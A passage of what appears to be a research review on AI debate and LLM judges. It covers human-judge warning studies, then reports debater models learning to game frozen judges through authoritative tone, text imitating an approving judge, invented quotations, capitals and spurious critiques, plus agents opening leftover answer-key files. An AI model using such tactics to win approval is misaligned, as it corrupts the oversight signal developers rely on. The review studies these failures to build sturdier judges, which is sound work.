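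Rhetoric was not the main thing keeping these judges from the truth. In the plain debates, they were right 75% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, or about 51% overall. A warning that removed every effect of rhetoric would have left them close to guessing. (Speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so part of the difference between 75% and 32% may come from two of the stories being easier.)

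### Suspicion and discrimination

A warning can make judges more suspicious, better at telling true from false, or both. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that each claim gives the judge some impression of truth, that true claims give stronger impressions on average, and that the judge accepts any claim whose impression exceeds a cut-off. Discrimination is how far apart the impressions of true and false claims lie, while response bias depends on where the cut-off is.

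If H is the share of true claims that the judge accepts and F is the share of false ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more suspicion.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones before training, and 60% of true claims and 28% of false ones afterward. Training raises c from −0.42 to 0.17 but leaves d′ at about 0.84. A researcher who tested only false claims would report that training had cut the judge's mistakes nearly in half. If the judge still accepted 80% of true claims after training, but only 28% of false ones, d′ would rise to 1.42.

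The percentage of correct verdicts can also be misleading, because it depends on the mix of true and false claims. With equal numbers of each, training raises this judge's accuracy from 65% to 66%. If four fifths of the claims are true, the same training lowers accuracy from 74% to 62%, and if four fifths are false, it raises accuracy from 56% to 70%. General suspicion can therefore raise accuracy when most of what the judge reads is false, even though the judge has learned nothing about any particular claim.

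These formulas assume that the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, prefer to avoid this assumption. They have people rate each item on a scale, then calculate the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots H against F at every cut-off.

### Warned jurors

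Courts have warned jurors about unreliable evidence for decades. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested one such warning in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*. Their 335 online participants watched a roughly 35-minute murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the version with strong identification evidence, the officer running the photo lineup didn't know which man was the suspect, showed eight photos and told the witness that the culprit might not be among them. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, asked leading questions, showed five photos and confirmed the witness's choice afterwards.

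The judge in the video then read either a brief instruction modelled on Florida's or the instruction that New Jersey adopted in 2012. New Jersey's took about 15 minutes to read. It explains how memory fails, lists faults in lineup procedure, and tells jurors that a witness's confidence alone may not indicate reliability.

The table adds two earlier experiments that Papailiou and colleagues describe. Greene tested the Telfaire instruction, an older and more general warning. Pawlenko and colleagues showed students the I-I-Eye aid, a set of 24 slides on how to assess an identification. The last two columns are calculated from the conviction rates by treating a strong identification as the true claim and a weak one as the false claim.

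| What jurors received | Convicted, strong identification | Convicted, weak identification | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida-style instruction | 26% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 0.17 | 1.26 |
| No Telfaire instruction | 41% | 3% | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Telfaire instruction | 7% | 3% | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| Standard instructions (Pawlenko) | about 30% | about 30% | about 0 | 0.52 |
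| I-I-Eye slides | 55% | 16% | 1.12 | 0.43 |

The odds of conviction were 2.55 times as high under the Florida-style instruction as under New Jersey's, and the reduction was about the same for strong and weak identifications. New Jersey's instruction didn't destroy any discrimination, though, because jurors who heard the shorter one barely distinguished the two cases either. Greene's jurors did distinguish them until they heard the warning. (A later experiment on the Telfaire instruction found no increase in scepticism, but no gain in discrimination either.)

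Expert witnesses who testify about the weaknesses of memory have had similar effects. According to a research summary in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, they made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995. Researchers could assess discrimination in eight of those studies, and it improved in two.

Papailiou and colleagues consider several reasons why jurors discounted good evidence along with bad. Jurors are told that high stress impairs identification, for example, but not how much stress is high, so a juror in doubt may assume the worst. This can only be part of the explanation, since most of the differences between the strong and weak versions were clear-cut, such as five photos against eight. The length of the warning, a quarter of an hour, may also have made jurors worry about eyewitnesses in general, or they may have taken it as a hint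 from the judge that this one was unreliable. A juror who trusts the judge can then skip applying the criteria.

The flexible correction model, which the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed in the 1990s, explains overshooting more generally. People who think something is biasing them adjust their judgement based on their own beliefs about the direction and size of the bias. If they overestimate its size, they overshoot. In a hypothetical case, jargon raises a judge's estimate that an argument is correct by 7 percentage points, but the judge believes the effect is 20 points and subtracts that. The estimate ends up 13 points too low. If the jargon had no effect, the same correction would make the estimate 20 points too low. A judge who is warned about a bias but not told its size has to guess how much to correct.

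Papailiou and colleagues suggest giving the warning only where it applies, so that a court would read the passage on lineups only if the police had run the lineup badly. Similarly, a debate judge would be warned about quotations only when a program can't find one in the source. The judge would then get information about the debate at hand instead of a reason to distrust all debates.

### Trained investigators and news readers

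Police training in lie detection has also made people more suspicious and more confident without making them more accurate. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed videos of eight suspects, four of them guilty, denying a crime. The viewers were 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 students trained in interrogation techniques and 20 untrained students. The investigators were no better than the students at telling liars from truth-tellers, but they were more confident. People with more training and experience were more likely to call a suspect deceitful.

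The investigators differed from the students in more than training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an earlier experiment that comes closer. Observers trained to spot deception with the Reid technique, a police interrogation method, were less accurate and more confident than untrained observers. Misplaced confidence could do additional harm in a debate judge, because some schemes scale the debaters' rewards by the judge's stated confidence.

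Researchers studying online misinformation have tested training on far more people. In *Bad News*, a free browser game, players spread falsehoods and learn six techniques for doing so, including emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Good News about Bad News* reported a medium-to-large effect on how players rated the reliability of misleading headlines (d = 0.60, where d is the change in standard deviations).

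Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of this game and a similar one, *Go Viral!*. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players rated all news as less true after the games but got no better at telling true from fake. In the data from *Good News about Bad News*, suspicion rose by d = 0.47, while the change in players' ability to tell true from fake, d = 0.09, could be due to chance. *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* reports four independent replications that used more true tweets than the original study. In these, playing the game lowered belief in true tweets as much as in false ones, or almost as much.

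*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) retested the game's most favourable result. An Indian study of 1,002 people had found a sizeable gain in discrimination (d = 0.45), but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines but varied which set came first. Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Suspicion didn't change significantly either. The study was large enough to detect a gain of the original size but could have missed a small one.

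One proposed explanation for the game's failure is that its warning signs aren't specific to fake news. Reputable newspapers also published highly polarised coverage of COVID-19, for example. Training people to distrust a feature that true and false items share can only make them more suspicious of both. The same would be true of a judge trained to distrust confident wording when correct and incorrect debaters use it equally often.

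### Training that improved discrimination

The I-I-Eye slides produced the clearest gain in the table of juror studies, and c fell slightly, so those jurors were no more suspicious than the others. Unlike New Jersey's instruction, the slides came before the case and apparently from the researchers, so participants had no reason to take them as a hint about the witness. Participants could also go through the criteria before applying them. But they were students reading a written summary, and Papailiou and colleagues doubt that courts would adopt a slide presentation, though developers could use one much more easily.

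Feedback may also help. Leder and colleagues, who include the two psychologists who first evaluated *Bad News*, added exercises that told players whether their answers were right. Seabrooke and colleagues list the results. Among 2,558 people, those who did the exercises improved slightly in discrimination (d = 0.06), while those who only played the game didn't improve. Suspicion rose by 0.16 with the exercises and by 0.35 without them. In another of the team's experiments, with 882 people, discrimination rose by 0.19 and participants became slightly less suspicious.

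A study of 516 Swedish school students found that the area under the curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues call this gain negligible (d = 0.06). But if all 516 took both tests, the reported significance (p < .001) would require a standardised change of about 0.15, so the gain was probably larger than they suggest, though still small. The Swedish study had no control group. A meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which covered many kinds of inoculation besides games, concluded that inoculation improves discernment.

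Practice does not always improve judgment. *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) found that neither practice in classifying news nor playing *Bad News* made 282 Americans better at telling true from fake headlines than people who had done no training. The most promising training for a debate judge would show correct and incorrect arguments in both confident and hesitant wording and reveal the answer after each verdict, but none of these studies tried this with debates.

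### Debate without a warning

In a study by Carro and colleagues, human judges improved without any training in distrust. Participants first chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as mirror life. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of at most 100 words each, and chose again.

The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but that is only 7.6 points above guessing. The experimenters had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each subject, and the group started below chance. If everyone had forgotten their first answer and guessed, accuracy would have risen to 50%. The percentages would fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If those are the counts, the 95% interval for the final score is about 47% to 68%. A larger pool,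 which includes judges who later discussed the debate in groups, gives stronger evidence, with 61.3% answering correctly.

AI judges had less to gain, since most of the commercial models were already right 85% to 93% of the time before reading a debate. Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9% to 96.0% and GPT-4o from 86.4% to 84.8%, and neither change was significant. Low initial accuracy alone doesn't explain which judges benefit. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, started at 72.3% and fell to 47.5%. When instructed to hold a false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief the judge already holds.

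People can benefit from debate without being warned first, at least when the debaters are evenly matched in style. In this experiment, the same model argued both sides under the same word limit, and nobody had trained it to exploit the judges. When Liu and colleagues gave one side an advantage in style, the verdicts shifted. Developers can prevent some of that advantage without making judges more suspicious, for example by holding both debaters to the same length.

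Pooling several judges' votes is another option. In Carro and colleagues' data, majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weighting works only if confident judges are right more often, as they were in this experiment, where 75% of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 chose correctly. But Liu and colleagues' most confident judges, who rated themselves 6 or 7 out of 7, were right less than half the time.

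### What carries over to assigned-sides debate

Jurors decide whether a case meets a standard, as the judge does in proposer-critic debate. News readers and investigators also assess one item at a time. These studies are therefore most relevant to proposer-critic debate and consultancy, where general suspicion changes the verdicts.

If the judge in an assigned-sides debate picks whichever argument gives the stronger impression of truth, signal detection theory predicts

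share of correct verdicts = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Response bias doesn't appear in the formula. The invented judge with a d′ of 0.84 would be right about 72% of the time both before and after training. A warning that only made people suspicious would be useless here but harmless, provided that they distrusted both debaters equally.

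A warning about a particular style can change who wins, but it can help only if judges can tell who is using rhetoric to manipulate them. Liu and colleagues asked judges about this after the verdict. Of the 297 people who read a rewritten debate, 55% reported noticing biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 88 of the 297 correctly identified the biased side. People who said they were familiar with the rhetorical device in their debate were no less likely to be swayed by it.

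Those 88 people chose the rewritten side 47.7% of the time, compared with 63.2% for everyone else. An unbiased judge would choose it about half the time, because the experimenters rewrote the correct and the wrong side equally often. On average, these judges seem to have corrected by about the right amount. But some may have rejected a debater first and called it biased afterwards. They were hardly more accurate than the others (52.3% against 51.2%), as expected when the rhetoric is on the correct side half the time. A warning would raise accuracy only if debaters with wrong answers relied on rhetoric more than debaters with correct ones.

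Liu and colleagues also suggest directing judges' attention to evidence. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the rest. In a story about a stolen necklace, where heel marks identified the thief, the figures were 85% and 25%. But in a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% against 76%). In the two hardest stories, hardly anyone mentioned physical evidence. Advice to look for it might have helped with the necklace story, but a developer writing instructions for unanswered questions doesn't know which kind of evidence will matter.

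## What debaters learn when trained against a judge

A judge that does well on a fixed set of arguments can do much worse once models train to win its approval. In the simplest case, one model trains without an opponent against a frozen judge.

### One model against one judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school word problems. The judge saw each problem and the model's solution, but no reference answer, and had to say yes or no without reasoning first. The more strongly the judge leaned towards yes, the higher the model's reward. The table shows what happened to the smaller, half-billion-parameter model over 150 training steps. Wang measured both columns on 200 problems outside the training set.

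| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

By the end of training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 91% of answers although only 25% of all answers were correct, so it must have accepted at least 66 of every 75 wrong ones. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points during training.

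These models might have failed to improve under any reward, so Wang also trained them with the true answers as the reward. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then gained 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), which suggests that the judges had held it back. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve with the judges is only weak evidence about them. Its losses are stronger evidence, because its accuracy fell with most of the judges but ended at 32%, about where it began, with the true answers.

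Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end (rank correlation −0.69 over the 12 pairings). Size alone doesn't explain this. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training moved the false acceptance rate 37% of the way from its initial value to 100% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly ordinary-looking solutions. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Padding doesn't seem to explain why judges accepted wrong answers either. In the one pairing for which Wang gives lengths, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the others 183. Presentation did sometimes change, though. With the smaller Llama judge, models changed how they marked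 their final result and adopted a phrase common in Llama's own answers.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own answers and trained it over two rounds to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer with little reasoning. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

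Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, it might have become a more lenient judge. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the answers. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after one round, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted had also become shorter on average, although nobody had trained the judge to penalize length.

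Many of these errors fooled other models too. A Gemma judge went from accepting 76% of wrong answers to accepting 92%, and a Llama judge went from 48% to 57%. Even when Zhou required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to agree, they passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Wang found less transfer. Errors that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, so a second judge may catch some errors the first misses, depending on the pair.

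How much a model can gain this way depends on how often it is wrong. Zhou points out that the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the Qwen3 models could reason step by step and got 76% to 88% of problems right, the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's cut false acceptances from 72% to about 1%, but this requires a judge that can solve the problem.

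### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this kind of judge hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the trained model started slightly below that but soon overtook it. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's votes that were favourable. In the proposer-critic version, the same model played both roles under different prompts, and neither the opponent nor the judge could see its private reasoning. The experimenters used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a third version that also used them as a reward and served as a rough ceiling.

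To track how well the judge was doing, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP counts correct answers the judge accepts, and TN counts wrong answers it rejects. FP counts wrong answers it accepts, and FN counts correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this score during training.

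In an invented example, 60 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 54 of the correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient is 0.62. If training makes the judge more credulous, so that it accepts 57 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.23. If a harsh critic instead leads it to accept only 18 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.24. The coefficient is nearly the same for these opposite problems, so a developer also needs to check how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

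Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed steady for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate (the baseline), 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with true answers as the reward (the ceiling). Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

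The two-point difference is less certain than it looks because it comes from four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the steadiness more important in practice, which seems right, because a developer can stop training at the peak only by measuring accuracy, and that requires the true answers that debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

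The baseline model's tactics were mostly rhetorical. It wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers also included text imitating the judge or an approving critic. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, nine letters arrive in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter on the pile. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The model assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and got 128. The judge repeated the assumption and accepted the answer. A critic could have pointed out in one sentence that letter 9 may have been typed before lunch or may arrive partway through the afternoon. Counting those cases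 gives 704.

### What replaced the long critiques

Kenton and colleagues prompted their judge to "Ignore persuasive language". In debates, they also told it that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. Even so, in early experiments the critiques kept getting longer until the critic won on almost every problem, and the researchers report that accuracy collapsed. All of their published judge prompts include the instruction to ignore persuasive language, so the results don't show how much it helped.

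The experimenters then limited critiques, but not the proposer's solution, to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Training went similarly under all three limits, and the critic no longer won by length. Instead, it came to rely on pointing out steps that the proposer had actually skipped or failed to justify, and on quibbling about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real.

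The critic's quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but the reward scheme made them worthwhile. If the judge would otherwise accept a correct solution unanimously, the critic earns nothing by conceding but 0.125 by winning a single vote with a quibble. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

It did this even though it was usually prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It behaved the same way when prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Training also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. The proposer learned to ignore those instructions and solve the problems, because correct solutions earned more reward. Telling debaters to be sincere, or to express only real doubts, would probably have just as little effect if the judge rewarded something else.

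The published transcripts include a success and a failure for the critic, both under a standard judge. In one, the proposer calculated a minimum from a value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. In the other, the proposer correctly solved a logarithm problem, but the critic claimed that the solution contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

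A judge that couldn't check the mathematics was much easier to bluff. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals. Nearly all its valid objections were about copying errors. When the proposer was allowed to reply, it also turned to capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. With this extra turn, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the standard judge did without it.

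This is the closest observed case of blocking one stylistic tactic and seeing what debaters use instead. The critic found real gaps and quibbled when the judge could follow the mathematics, but bluffed when the judge couldn't. Even with the standard judge, critics under the 150-word limit started using bold text and forceful language again and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy held up.

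However, a word limit creates a different incentive from a judge that penalizes length. Under a 100-word limit, a critic gains nothing by cutting a 90-word objection to 40 words. A length penalty can reward a debater for leaving out its explanation, as in the earlier example of adjusting scores for length. The word limits give no evidence about how debaters would respond to that incentive. They can also be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words.

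Kenton and colleagues also tried requiring the proposer to write short numbered steps, which should have been easier for the judge to check. In this version, which had no critic, accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and later fell faster. They suspect that the formatting rules took effort away from the mathematics.

The debaters also didn't seem to abandon tactics and later return to them. The experimenters matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved for about the first quarter of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that, neither consistently beat its earlier opponents, and there was no clear cycling. This check measures only win rates, so it could miss changes in style that didn't affect them.

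### Rewarding a critic for the truth

Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding the critic for correct verdicts from the judge instead of for rejections, a change that might be expected to improve the critic's behavior. They used true answers and a proposer that no longer changed. The critic now had to defend correct solutions and attack wrong ones.

The critic learned slowly. The same kind of model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the experimenters rewarded it only for that, so lack of mathematical skill wasn't the critic's main obstacle. It had more trouble getting the judge to agree. The experimenters guess that the judge stuck too closely to its first impression, or that its verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn which arguments worked, but they didn't test either explanation.

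The two problems would make each other worse. Suppose a vague objection to a wrong answer has a 30% chance of winning each of the judge's eight votes, and a clear one has a 40% chance. The clear objection will still get fewer votes about a quarter of the time and tie about a fifth of the time. If a more distrustful judge gives the clear objection only a 32% chance per vote, training needs far more attempts to average out the noise. Critics may therefore learn very slowly that accurate objections are rewarded if the judge has learned to distrust critics in general.

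### Why other experiments came out differently

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which another team also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. That team's proposer became more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the starting point, since the other team used easier problems that its model could already solve and assess. The other team also limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues believe was meant to leave room for improvement.

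Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because a proposer learns from the difference between the average rewards for its correct and wrong answers. In the invented example with the harsh critic, the judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. It makes many mistakes, but a correct answer still gets 0.2 more reward on average. In the example with the credulous judge, the rates are 95% and 80%, so the difference is only 0.15. If a critic wins nearly every time, both rates approach zero, and so does the difference. That could explain why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues set no word limits, although they don't claim to understand the mechanism in detail.

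Arcadia Alignment, a research group, avoided training altogether and selected among many sampled arguments. For each question, it generated 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and, in some versions, 20 replies to each critique. The debaters were mainly copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a weaker open model acted as judge. Choosing the answer with the best score out of n random draws imitates optimization against the judge. If the judge's ranking runs from 1 for the worst of N answers to N for the best, the probability of choosing the answer with rank k is

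P(k) = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers, a single draw is the judge's favorite 2% of the time, while the best of 20 draws is the favorite 33% of the time. A developer can therefore raise the pressure on the proposer or the critic by taking more draws, without running new debates.

Selecting the answers the judge rated highest raised the proposer's win rate on programming problems but lowered its accuracy. The same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Adding a critic countered the loss of accuracy on programming problems and also helped on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference, though the study covered only 28 questions and its estimates became noisier as selection grew stricter.

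This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer because, in preliminary runs, debates with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. The difference between selection and training may explain the conflict. Arcadia Alignment chose among answers to one question at a time, so the proposer couldn't develop a tactic that worked on every question. In reinforcement learning it can, and a frozen critic may face tactics it never learns to answer. Arcadia Alignment recognizes this limitation and suggests that stronger critics might matter once the proposer is under more optimization pressure.

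Its debaters also could not reason privately, which hurt the critics. A critic would often announce several supposed flaws and withdraw each one before finding a real error. By then the judge was suspicious and likely to doubt the valid objection too, even though the critic had been honest about its uncertainty.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran the closest experiment to debiasing a judge before training debaters. They used assigned-sides debates about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, initially agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time. They therefore trained it on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies, which made it more accurate and better calibrated. They then trained small Llama 3 debaters and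 consultants against it.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The tactics that persuaded the trained judge also worked on an untrained GPT-4o, and the correlation between debaters' win rates with the two judges was 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned what appealed to one particular judge.

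The consultants are a small example of adaptation to a less credulous judge. At first the judge sided with them only 36% of the time, perhaps because it had been trained on transcripts by people and stronger models, whose arguments were different. Training the consultants raised this to 50% but didn't make the judge more accurate. The trained consultants appear to have used fewer quotations, though the drop was barely significant, and almost everything they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues had corrected the judge's readiness to agree but not its response to confidence or length, so their results can't show whether correcting for style makes debaters change their style.

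Refutation also contributed little to the debaters' improvement. The judge was about as accurate after one round, in which neither side had seen the other's argument, as after two. It was 75% accurate when shown separate arguments from two consultants side by side, compared with 77% for debate. Debaters improved mainly by presenting evidence, which worked because the judge had no access to the story but could see verified quotations from it. In mathematics there was nothing comparable to quote. The small benefit from debaters responding to each other matters for feigned doubt, because people usually hope an opponent will expose it.

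The two studies also measure different things. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side and counted how often the judge chose correctly, while Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer and counted how often that answer was right. A debate can inform a judge without making either debater more likely to answer correctly on its own.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a clear failure with another protocol, prover-estimator debate. A prover splits its answer into smaller claims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim it thinks the estimator has badly misjudged, and the process repeats until a trusted checker can settle the matter. In theory, honest provers should do well if the estimator is well calibrated.

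In practice, the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that gave it no information. Guan and Hou retrained the estimator after every round to bring its probabilities closer to the truth, so updating an evaluator did not by itself prevent exploitation. They blame a mismatch between the strategies rewarded in theory and those a model can learn through training, and they argue that the small size of their models can't fully explain the failure. But both roles began as a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training, so lack of ability remains a strong alternative explanation.

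### Feigned doubt and terseness as a prediction

None of these experiments both trains debaters against a judge debiased against rhetoric and measures hedging, brevity and accuracy. The claim that debaters would respond to such a judge with feigned doubt or terse answers is therefore a prediction, not a finding.

There is some support for the idea that debaters would learn to feign doubt. If a cue takes no effort to copy, debaters have a reason to copy it whenever the judge rewards it, and critics did find new tactics after Kenton and colleagues limited their length. Zhou's accepted errors show that wrong answers can become both shorter and more convincing. But the style that developed under Kenton and colleagues' judge was emphatic, not hesitant, even though the judge's prompt said to ignore persuasive language. Feigned doubt would probably spread only if a judge favored hedged answers,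 and telling a judge to ignore persuasion may not have that effect.

A proposer seems more likely to learn terseness than feigned doubt, because omitting an explanation also removes steps that a critic could attack. Terseness would still lose against a judge that accepts an answer only if it includes those steps. The two habits could therefore appear under different judges, so a developer who finds one shouldn't assume that the other will follow.

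To test the prediction, an experimenter would have to train identical debaters against both the original judge and the debiased one. Without the group trained against the original judge, shorter answers would prove little, since the answers in Zhou's study also became shorter under a judge that had not been debiased. The experimenter would also have to count hedges separately in correct and wrong answers. If the debiased judge's approval rose along with hedging in wrong answers, while accuracy fell behind that of the other group, feigned doubt would be a likely cause. If hedging increased but accuracy kept pace, only the debaters' style would have changed.

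## Testing a judge for overcorrection and correcting it during training

A developer can test a debiased judge for overcorrection before training any debaters against it. Debaters adapt to the judge only once that training starts, so adaptation needs separate checks during training.

### Testing the judge before training

The developer prepares test pairs from questions with known answers, as with the balanced training pairs. In one version of each pair, the correct argument is confident and the wrong one is hedged. The other version swaps these styles. The original and debiased judges both decide every pair in both speaking orders.

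Here are invented results for 200 pairs in each cell:

| | Original judge | Debiased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer confident, wrong answer hedged | 92% | 71% |
| Correct answer hedged, wrong answer confident | 64% | 88% |
| Average | 78% | 79.5% |
| Gap (first row minus second) | +28 points | −17 points |

The judge used to favor confident arguments and now favors hedged ones. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this and conclude that debiasing had helped a little. Chance is unlikely to explain the new gap, since its 95% interval is −0.17 ± 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29/200 + 0.88 × 0.12/200), or about −25 to −9 points. With 50 pairs per cell, the interval would only just exclude zero.

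The debiased judge is also no better at comparing content. If the developer converts each accuracy to a z-score, as in signal detection theory, the average across the two kinds of pair is 0.88 before debiasing and 0.86 after. A judge with that average that ignored wording would be right about 81% of the time on both kinds. Average accuracy rose only because the judge now leans towards hedging less strongly than it used to lean towards confidence.

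In real debates, the two kinds of pair may not be equally common. The answers that Sadi and colleagues collected implied odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favor of the unhedged answer. At those odds, the original judge would be right in 84% of mixed pairs and the debiased judge in 76%. Under the normal-curve model, the best gap for those odds is about +30 points. This judge therefore hardly needed debiasing, at least until debaters learn to fake confidence.

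The developer then repeats the test with long and short arguments, and with explained and bare ones. The target differs for explanations because a bare argument leaves out the reasons. If the steps of the correct argument are sound and the wrong argument contains a false step, the judge should do clearly better when the correct argument is the explained one, and a gap near zero would be a warning sign.

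Pairs in which both arguments have the same style are also useful, because they show whether the judge has become worse at telling correct arguments from incorrect ones. The accuracy gap between kinds of pairs can miss this loss, since the gap is zero for a judge whose accuracy falls to 60% on every kind.

The test questions must be different from the ones the developer used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt was tuned on a subset of 15 cases and matched human labels exactly in 80% of them. On the full suite of 54 code repositories, the same prompt matched the labels in 51.9%. If the suite includes the 15 cases and each case counts once, the judge matched the labels on 12 of the 15 and only 16 of the other 39.

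### Watching fresh debates during training

The developer sets aside questions with known answers, never uses them for rewards, and has the current debaters argue them at regular intervals during training. The debaters must not have access to the answers. In early runs of the system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could get the answer key by opening files left over from earlier evaluations.

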